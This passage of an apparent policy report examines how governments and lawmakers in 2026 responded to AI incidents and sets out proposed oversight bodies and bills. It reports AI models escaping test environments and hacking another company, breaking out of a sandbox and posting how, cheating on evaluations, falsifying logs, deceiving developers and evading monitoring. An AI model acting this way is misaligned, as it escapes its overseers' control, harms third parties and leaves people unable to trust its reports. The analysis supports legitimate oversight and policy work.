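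By then many people had heard the earlier version. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) appeared the day after the first statement. "Hacked" describes the event as a computer crime, and "rogue" suggests that the model was out of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. That distinction is too long for a headline, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to fix.

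Companies often preferred to describe the incidents as failures of containment. OpenAI's report on the September escape described a gap in its "controls over network restrictions". Anthropic said that in its July cases Claude, its AI model, had not deliberately tried to escape. These descriptions may be accurate, but they direct attention to a model's containment and away from why the model went through a gap. Closing that gap would not change what the model does when it finds another.

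Members of Congress were more inclined to blame the companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked about "incidents of AI models going rogue" (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hawley was thus accusing the company of negligence while also raising the idea of a system acting outside anyone's control. Negligence is probably easier for an investigator to pursue, because it requires only evidence of what people knew and failed to do.

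The Trump administration described the visa applications in several ways in one statement. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI, called the model's actions "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally involves an intent to deceive, and no person had intended this. The task force also demanded that companies report incidents, repair the damage and add safeguards, and warned them against "a failure to take responsibility". A State Department official stressed that nobody had hacked the department's systems.

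The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), described the Anthropic agents more directly as "acting on their own". The officials' statements relied more on ideas from security and law enforcement. The agencies involved in the OpenAI cases also answered a familiar question. A spokesman for the Securities and Exchange Commission said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", which was reassuring about the commission's data but did not address why the agents had exceeded their instructions.

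### What Congress did with the incidents

House members responded to the Hugging Face attack on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, by unveiling a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Two days is little time to draft a bill, so its sponsors had probably started earlier, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

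In his September letter, Hawley announced a Senate investigation of the attack and asked OpenAI 16 questions. A subcommittee on disaster management was responsible for the investigation, an example of how Congress also has to fit new problems into existing bodies.

Coxon's resignation had the clearest effect on legislation, though of these cases it fits the definition of a focusing event worst. Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). By September 10, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks said the resignation was a large part of the motivation.

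The resignation moved legislators more than the attack did, but their effects are hard to separate because the letter arrived less than two weeks after OpenAI's full report on Hugging Face. The attack supplied evidence that models could escape control, and Coxon and Hubinger gave legislators a simple account of where that might lead. Another reason for the letter's greater influence is that political attention depends on media coverage and mobilization as well as damage, as Birkland found in his work on disasters. The senators may also have found the letter a convenient explanation for a bill they already wanted.

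OpenAI also tried to use the moment. On September 9 it asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including two that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, on independent assessments and AI auditors. Its support may have been sincere, but a company that helps write the first national rules can also influence how those rules define the problem.

Other members revived older proposals. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their plan for federal AI evaluations. In their letter, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" and the damage that agents could do to "our cyber infrastructure". Representative Ted Lieu promoted requiring a switch that lets people turn off an AI system.

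Opponents were strong enough to delay all of this. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". In late September, he agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but soon afterward he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

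Public opinion is harder to judge from these events. A hundred million views measures attention, and the total includes people who disagreed with Coxon or live in other countries. Asking people only whether AI is dangerous would not settle much either, because a respondent might be thinking of hackers, lost jobs or a model that resists correction. To detect support for work on misalignment, pollsters would need to ask separate questions about systems that act without instructions and systems that criminals use. They would also need to ask again months later, since attention to offshore drilling returned almost to normal within about four months of the Gulf explosion.

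### Test results as warnings

Governments sometimes act on a test result without waiting for an incident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. The American Conservative's *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI* adds that Mythos's skill at exploiting software flaws had alarmed officials and helped prompt an executive order.

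These warnings were about what a hostile person or government might do by misusing the model, and the Commerce Department already had a legal power that seemed to fit. Evidence of misalignment had a less obvious effect. In April, Anthropic reported that a model being tested had followed an instruction to break out of its isolated environment and send a message. The model then posted details of how it had escaped on several public websites, without being asked. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), coverage mainly concerned the model's hacking ability. The database did not list the posting as an incident until July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. At least in this case, a real attack seems to have changed how people classified an earlier test.

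By July there was more evidence of the same sort. Anthropic had run simulations on 14 models from six companies, looking for cases in which a model helped with a harmful request or pursued motivations of its own. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau rightly cautioned that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, so it is unclear what they prove about ordinary use. The lead researcher replied that the scenarios still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

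Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. After OpenAI published a report in July on misaligned behavior in its internal models, the blogger thezvi wrote, "We have become numb to all this". He argued that observers expected models to misbehave and responded only when the behavior got in the way of using them.

Evidence of misalignment from a test is also harder for officials to act on than a jailbreak, because they have to decide what a model's behavior in an artificial setting implies about its behavior elsewhere. A jailbreak is easier to understand because it means an attacker could do the same thing.

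### A window for misalignment or for cybersecurity

People who think the incidents opened a policy window for misalignment can point to OpenAI's conclusions. The company traced the Hugging Face attack partly to its own training, published evidence that the behavior had grown during that training, and said the models were approaching a level where real loss of control was possible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman had already said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Some of the proposals in Congress also dealt with keeping control of a model, which lawmakers would be unlikely to propose in response to an ordinary break-in.

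The visa applications also support this reading, even if a technical fault was part of their cause. Because the model had used a public form, a cyber agency could have noted that there was no breach and closed the case. Instead, the task force told all AI companies to report and correct such behavior. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a report on AI risks that lists "model control and accountability" separately from cybersecurity.

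One argument for a cybersecurity window is that officials and companies had spent weeks before the July attack debating how government should respond to models that find software flaws (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so they already had a use for the attack when it happened. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the attack's real lesson is about securing an internet on which AI agents are now participants, which no company can do alone.

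OpenAI's investigation gives this view some technical support. The models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ordinary customers. OpenAI's monitoring system, which it had not applied to the test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. These are the kinds of controls that security specialists know how to require and inspect. They make a misaligned model less likely to do damage, but they don't show whether the model would behave well if it found a way around them.

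Most officials in 2026 seem to have treated the incidents more as cybersecurity problems than as evidence of misalignment. They asked whether anyone had breached a system or taken private data, and demanded quick reports and repairs. They were also genuinely interested in "rogue" systems, but they could use that word to express alarm without deciding whether the cause was the model, its surroundings or the company. Representative Greg Casar came closer to the problem of misalignment in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its security incidents. He asked what the company still did not know about each one, and whether it would continue to pursue self-improving AI before it could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.

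## How government AI bodies have handled misalignment so far

When the AI incidents of 2026 began, Britain and the United States each had a government body that tested advanced AI. Both had started in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and both governments dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. In October 2026 the White House added a third body, the Super Intelligence Force. If either government makes misalignment the core task of any body, it will probably be one of these three.

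### Britain's institute after the change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and announced a team to study criminal misuse. Anyone going by the announcement would have expected work on misalignment to shrink.

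The UK AI Security Institute's work on misalignment grew for about a year. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without human help. That summer it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In the UK government's announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said alignment was "at the heart" of the institute's work. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

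The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems for applicants to work on: how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that don't try. These correspond to the two lines of defense that Shah and colleagues proposed. The page describes the danger as a risk to "our collective security", so the institute kept alignment research going under its new name partly by describing it as security work.

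As of June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas, three of which concerned how AI systems behave. Alignment research examined how reliably systems do what people intend. Control research looked for ways to oversee systems that might be somewhat misaligned. Autonomy research included studying whether systems could manipulate people or evade control.

The growth in grants then stalled. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that the institute expected a second round later in the year. In March the institute still planned to reopen applications in the summer. By August it thought a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute may just have been busy with the 60 projects already under way.

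The institute's newest funding is also, at least officially, for purposes other than misalignment. The institute had £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the government's aim of making the country resilient to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Most of those are forms of misuse. The institute can presumably spend some of the money on misalignment, but ministers will want results on the threats they named.

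### Who works there and what they can do

The institute's technical staff grew from just over 30 in its early days to more than 100 by June 2026. The total doesn't show how many study misalignment, but some of the institute's leaders know the subject well. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The FBI's first intelligence analysts didn't have comparable standing, because detectives still ran the field offices.

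The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed quickly. In June the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

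The AI Security Institute can also investigate misalignment directly. It has advertised for researchers to join a Model Transparency team, whose concerns include models gaming propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. If the insurer's falsified scan logs reached this team, its researchers could study why the model had lied and whether it might lie elsewhere.

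However, they could not order the developer to correct the model. The institute tests, publishes and advises, and its advice reaches the top of government. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) set out the institute's view in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated November 29. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

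Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee the next day. He mentioned a fresh example of misuse, citing evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) prioritises the principle that people must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. The institute's concern with control is now stated government policy, but it hasn't yet led to a decision about any particular model.

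### What CAISI tests

The American body moved further from its original purpose. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which specializes in measurement. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024. Its first head of AI safety was a prominent alignment researcher, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release.

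In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to develop voluntary standards. He also told it to test AI systems for national security risks, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. CAISI's director works within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and ultimately under Lutnick, who was still commerce secretary in December 2026.

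This list allows work on misalignment but doesn't require it. CAISI's best-known study of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents that ran on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it measures how easily an attacker can misuse an agent, not whether the agent is misaligned.

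CAISI's staff have nevertheless seen something close to misalignment in their own tests. In late 2025 they described models that cheated, for instance by looking up published solutions to hacking exercises or crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. They treated the cheating mainly as a threat to the tests' accuracy, and advised evaluators to check the models' transcripts and write clearer rules. The advice is sound, but it is very similar to the standards body's response in the invented example, where it classified a model's dishonesty as a testing gap.

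In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents, and it listed models that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker among the risks. This is absorption, since CAISI treated misalignment as one more threat to a computer system, but it gives the agency's security specialists a reason to study it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already given them another reason by proposing a research program on AI control and interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model). The Defense Department's research agency would lead the program, with CAISI as a partner.

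### The June 2026 order and the export controls

CAISI has no power to stop a model's release, but in June 2026 the government began restricting releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes two steps that are hard to reconcile. An executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

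Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

Few people would have expected an administration so opposed to AI regulation to force a company to withdraw its best products. By the fifth marker, this decision is the strongest sign of change in either country. But the legal power and the worry behind it were both familiar. Officials acted because of a reported jailbreak, and they used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Those controls would have been a much poorer fit for evidence that a model had lied to its own users.

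Export controls are also poorly suited to misalignment in practice. They help against foreign hackers by keeping the model out of their hands, but a misaligned model can do harm from its developer's own computers before anyone exports it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The 30 days of early access could be more useful, because testers could examine how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Outsiders cannot tell whether testers do this. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

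### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
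2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The first layer goes beyond CAISI's 2025 instructions. It names alignment, and it applies during training, the stage at which OpenAI's agent escaped in September. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. That promise applies even when no one is misusing the model.

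But the work falls to the companies, and the accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

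The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

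The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor who starts early might persuade a company to adopt better standards. But each company can largely choose what its auditor will examine, and the easiest controls to audit are probably those that restrict a model's access to computers. An auditor could confirm that all these controls work without learning much about what the model would do if they were removed.

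Offshore regulators could fail an oil company for managing its hazards badly, and opponents of a dam could sue over a careless impact statement. The accord gives nobody a comparable way to object to a careless audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that now oversees the accord. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as other members.

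The White House AI task force's main job is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for. That could include assigning misalignment to an agency. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, so they should end on about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Its three parts will cover cybersecurity, including the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

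The last of these, controlling models, is the closest any American body has come to putting misalignment on its formal agenda. It is also the only one of the three topics that doesn't clearly belong to an existing agency. Several agencies have long worked on cybersecurity and biosecurity and will know how to use a chapter on either. Even if the advisers write a good chapter on controlling models, the task force will still have to decide who should act on it.

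Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The first three categories come from computer security. The task force's first case, the Anthropic model's visa applications, belongs under "other issues" because it involved no hack. A separate category for models that exceed their instructions would let officials count such cases, including some that caused no damage, which are often the easiest to learn from.

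The members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. He would know this model well, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers.

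In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, accepts that self-regulation can be effective. But Nguyen argues that safety, security and public trust also require working with others, including the government. The stockbrokers' case supports this, because their industry body works under a commission that can reject its rules and review its penalties. No agency has that authority over AI companies.

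### How much of this is new

The table applies the five markers to the three bodies.

| Marker | AI Security Institute | CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Security, with alignment and control as research areas | Standards, innovation and national security | AI's risks and opportunities, including "model control" |
| Money and staff | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | Leaders who also have other jobs |
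| Hiring and promotion | Alignment researchers in senior posts | An alignment researcher in an early senior post | Senior officials from other fields |
| Cases and success | Tests of models' tendencies as well as abilities | Mostly tests of abilities and security | Reports of incidents |
| Decisions | Advice to ministers and companies | Tests and guidance; the department controls exports | Deadlines for voluntary pledges |

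The British institute has gone furthest. Its staff did more work on misalignment, a newer problem, while its name moved toward an older category, security. This is unusual, because agencies more often adopt new words while their work stays the same, as the FBI did when it made counterterrorism a priority in 1998. The arrangement could be stable, since a minister who wants security will keep paying for it. But if budgets tighten, officials may ask which projects make the country more secure this year, and that would be harder to show for research on future systems than for work on cyberattacks.

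In the United States, officials have mostly absorbed misalignment into their existing work. They used export controls against a powerful model, an incident hotline for unexpected behavior, and auditors for weak oversight, all tools they already understood. The new elements are the accord's mention of alignment during training, the reporting of conduct that involved no breach, and the science advisers' work on control, though none of these is yet any official's main job.

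Absorption may still do a lot of good. Auditors who check that a company logs its agents' actions would have caught the insurer's problem sooner. Many of the failures in 2026 involved weak containment, so containment specialists are a sensible first choice. Absorption is weaker against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because these tools all depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong.

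### Pay and competition for staff

To go beyond absorption, a government needs people who understand misalignment, and it has to hire them away from the companies it oversees. In 2025 the British institute advertised pay of about £145,000 for its most senior technical recruits. More than half of that was a special allowance, because the ordinary civil service salary was under £70,000. In the United States, the ceiling on ordinary federal salaries was about $195,000. Leading AI companies advertised research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars, often with shares.

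The AI Security Institute competes for recruits on terms other than salary, offering early access to unreleased models, ample computing power and direct influence on how governments deal with AI. This evidently works for some people, since its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another advantage is that its researchers can compare models from rival companies.

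Kupor's place on the task force could help with American recruitment. In December 2025 his office announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Two years is long enough to build a good test, but probably too short for many of them to rise to posts with authority over career officials. Without that authority, they could end up like the FBI's early analysts.

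A less visible drawback of hiring from AI companies is that a tester who hopes to return to one may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. Teodoro argued that outside hires often care about their standing in their profession. In most of the professions that changed an agency, such as biology, many respected members worked at universities or for other public bodies, whereas the most prominent employers in AI are the companies being examined. However, researchers inside those companies issued some of the harshest public warnings of 2026, so the profession does not simply share its employers' interests.

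### Dependence on companies for access

Even a well-staffed government body can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The British institute has early access to leading models and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. A company that disliked a result could give testers less time or information the next time, and outsiders might never find out.

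Companies also pay for some of the research. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also fund it. Britain's new AI biosecurity lab will depend more heavily on companies. The government is investing £100 million, while EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources.

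This closeness can be useful. Nobody outside OpenAI could have traced the Hugging Face attack to a particular training run, and testers who understand how companies train models ask better questions. The Alignment Project's supporters also include the Canadian and Australian governments and several charities. Carpenter considered varied coalitions of this kind valuable, and this one may help keep alignment research funded if one backer loses interest.

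*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. If ministers gave it the power to block models, companies might voluntarily share less with it, so ministers would probably also have to give it a legal right to information. The American government has more leverage, since it has shown that it can take a model off the market. It could use that leverage to get access for misalignment tests, but there is no public sign that it has.

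### Four conditions for misalignment

The ratings below cover only misalignment. A body could have a strong leader or a new organization for AI in general but have neither for misalignment.

| Condition | AI Security Institute | CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Outside professional hiring | Present | Partial | Absent |
| Separate body | Partial | Partial | Partial |
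| Mandate | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Leadership is strongest in Britain, where senior scientists at the institute know the subject and Prime Minister Burnham has made human control a principle. Even there it is only partial, because Burnham announced that principle only on November 30 and the institute's directors are new. In the United States, Lutnick directed CAISI toward standards and national security. Clayton and his colleagues have shown some leadership by demanding that companies report and correct what their models do. But they also manage intelligence agencies, consumer cases, a federal workforce and military technology, and the president they serve prefers that companies police themselves.

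The United States would get a higher rating for outside hiring if the accord's auditors counted. They may be skilled and independent, but they will work for the companies that hire them. They will gain their experience in private firms, where it cannot change what federal officials regard as success. CAISI gets a partial rating because it has employed alignment researchers but has no clear line of work for them.

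All three bodies specialize in AI, but not in misalignment specifically. Their AI focus helps somewhat, because staff do not have to report an AI problem on a form designed for defective household appliances. But within each body, misalignment still competes for attention with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are easier to explain to a minister and are already priorities for powerful agencies. Even a body devoted entirely to misalignment might not last. American agencies without a statutory basis tend to end sooner, and a task force with a 120-day assignment is even less secure.

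No statute requires any of the three to work on misalignment, although several bills in Congress would give CAISI new duties. The British institute is a directorate of a government department, and ministers can change its priorities as easily as they changed its name. Lutnick rewrote CAISI's purpose in the same way. When the British institute postponed its second round of alignment grants, no law required it to explain why, and no court or legislature could have insisted that it pay out the money.

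## Proposed AI laws and the conditions for mission change they rely on

Congress could give one of these bodies a duty to work on misalignment, and by early December 2026 members of Congress had made several proposals that might do so. States cannot assign work to a federal agency, but some have passed their own laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

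Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will take control of Congress that month. President Trump, who has dismissed the urgency of AI regulation, could still veto what they pass.

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, presenting it as a response to the year's incidents. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs saying that "no industry gets to police itself" while its models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy is a Republican, which made the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan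 bill of the three.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would presumably have a claim.

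SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people checking the work. If CAISI slowed a company's research because people could no longer follow it, it would be making a decision it would not have made under its current mission.

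The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in what a release carried by Targeted News Service calls a major AI safety package. It would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent verification organizations. Schiff had given his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

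Without licensing, a company can release a model unless somebody acts to stop it. A licensing law makes the company wait for approval, so officials must assess every model, including those that have caused no trouble.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the bill began with a worry about misuse. On July 23, they introduced the draft's section on frontier AI as a separate bill. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject.

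By then the sponsors had a new argument, the Hugging Face attack. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models. Kingdon's theory would predict this sequence, in which an event helps an existing proposal and changes some of its contents.

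Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill keeps the private verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, as SAFE and MONITOR do, whereas the July bill would have overridden many state laws on frontier AI.

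### How the FRONTIER Act would handle an incident

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a law could turn misalignment into a type of case. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
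- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last of these does not cover deception during a test designed to produce it. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if the model was still being used only internally. If people were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency.

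OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control. The 72-hour reporting period might have started in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. It is less clear whether the insurer's falsified scan logs would have to be reported, because that agent deceived a customer and the bill covers only deception of the developer. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so the case would count only if officials read the phrase broadly, and officials who already had too many reports might prefer a narrow reading.

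A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. The commerce secretary would choose this person, and the July text requires no experience and sets no fixed term. The only funding it authorizes for the office is fees to cover the cost of a register of developers. Congress was more careful when it set qualifications for FEMA's administrators after Hurricane Katrina.

Verifiers would do most of the technical work. Each of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the government at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

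The verifier mainly judges whether a company's precautions are adequate. Under the July text, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the cost-benefit analysis that the Army Corps of Engineers used for dams, and it has the same weakness. A developer can predict enormous benefits from new medicines and faster research, while nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will escape control. Without a binding safety standard, a verifier might find it hard to reject an optimistic calculation.

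### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require a way for people to shut down the most powerful models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million for disobeying a shutdown order.

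The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. This would give broad discretion to an agency whose core task is protecting computer networks. Its staff would know how to respond to a model attacking a power company, but might not see why the law should cover a model that lies about its work.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

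Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, well before the incidents they now cite. Solender reports that they have since told Senate leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request before they could deploy a system. Those that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

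The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario unusually broadly, to include a system that undermines oversight, acts outside its intended scope, or pursues goals its designers did not intend, which is close to the definition of misalignment. The insurer's agent would easily meet this definition. The program would test for such behavior, and within about a year the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

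The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Boin and colleagues found that agencies with a sunset clause like this tend to end sooner. A time limit can still be sensible for an experiment, because it makes Congress look at the results. But it would also give a researcher reason to hesitate before leaving a company for a government career.

### The Anthropic draft

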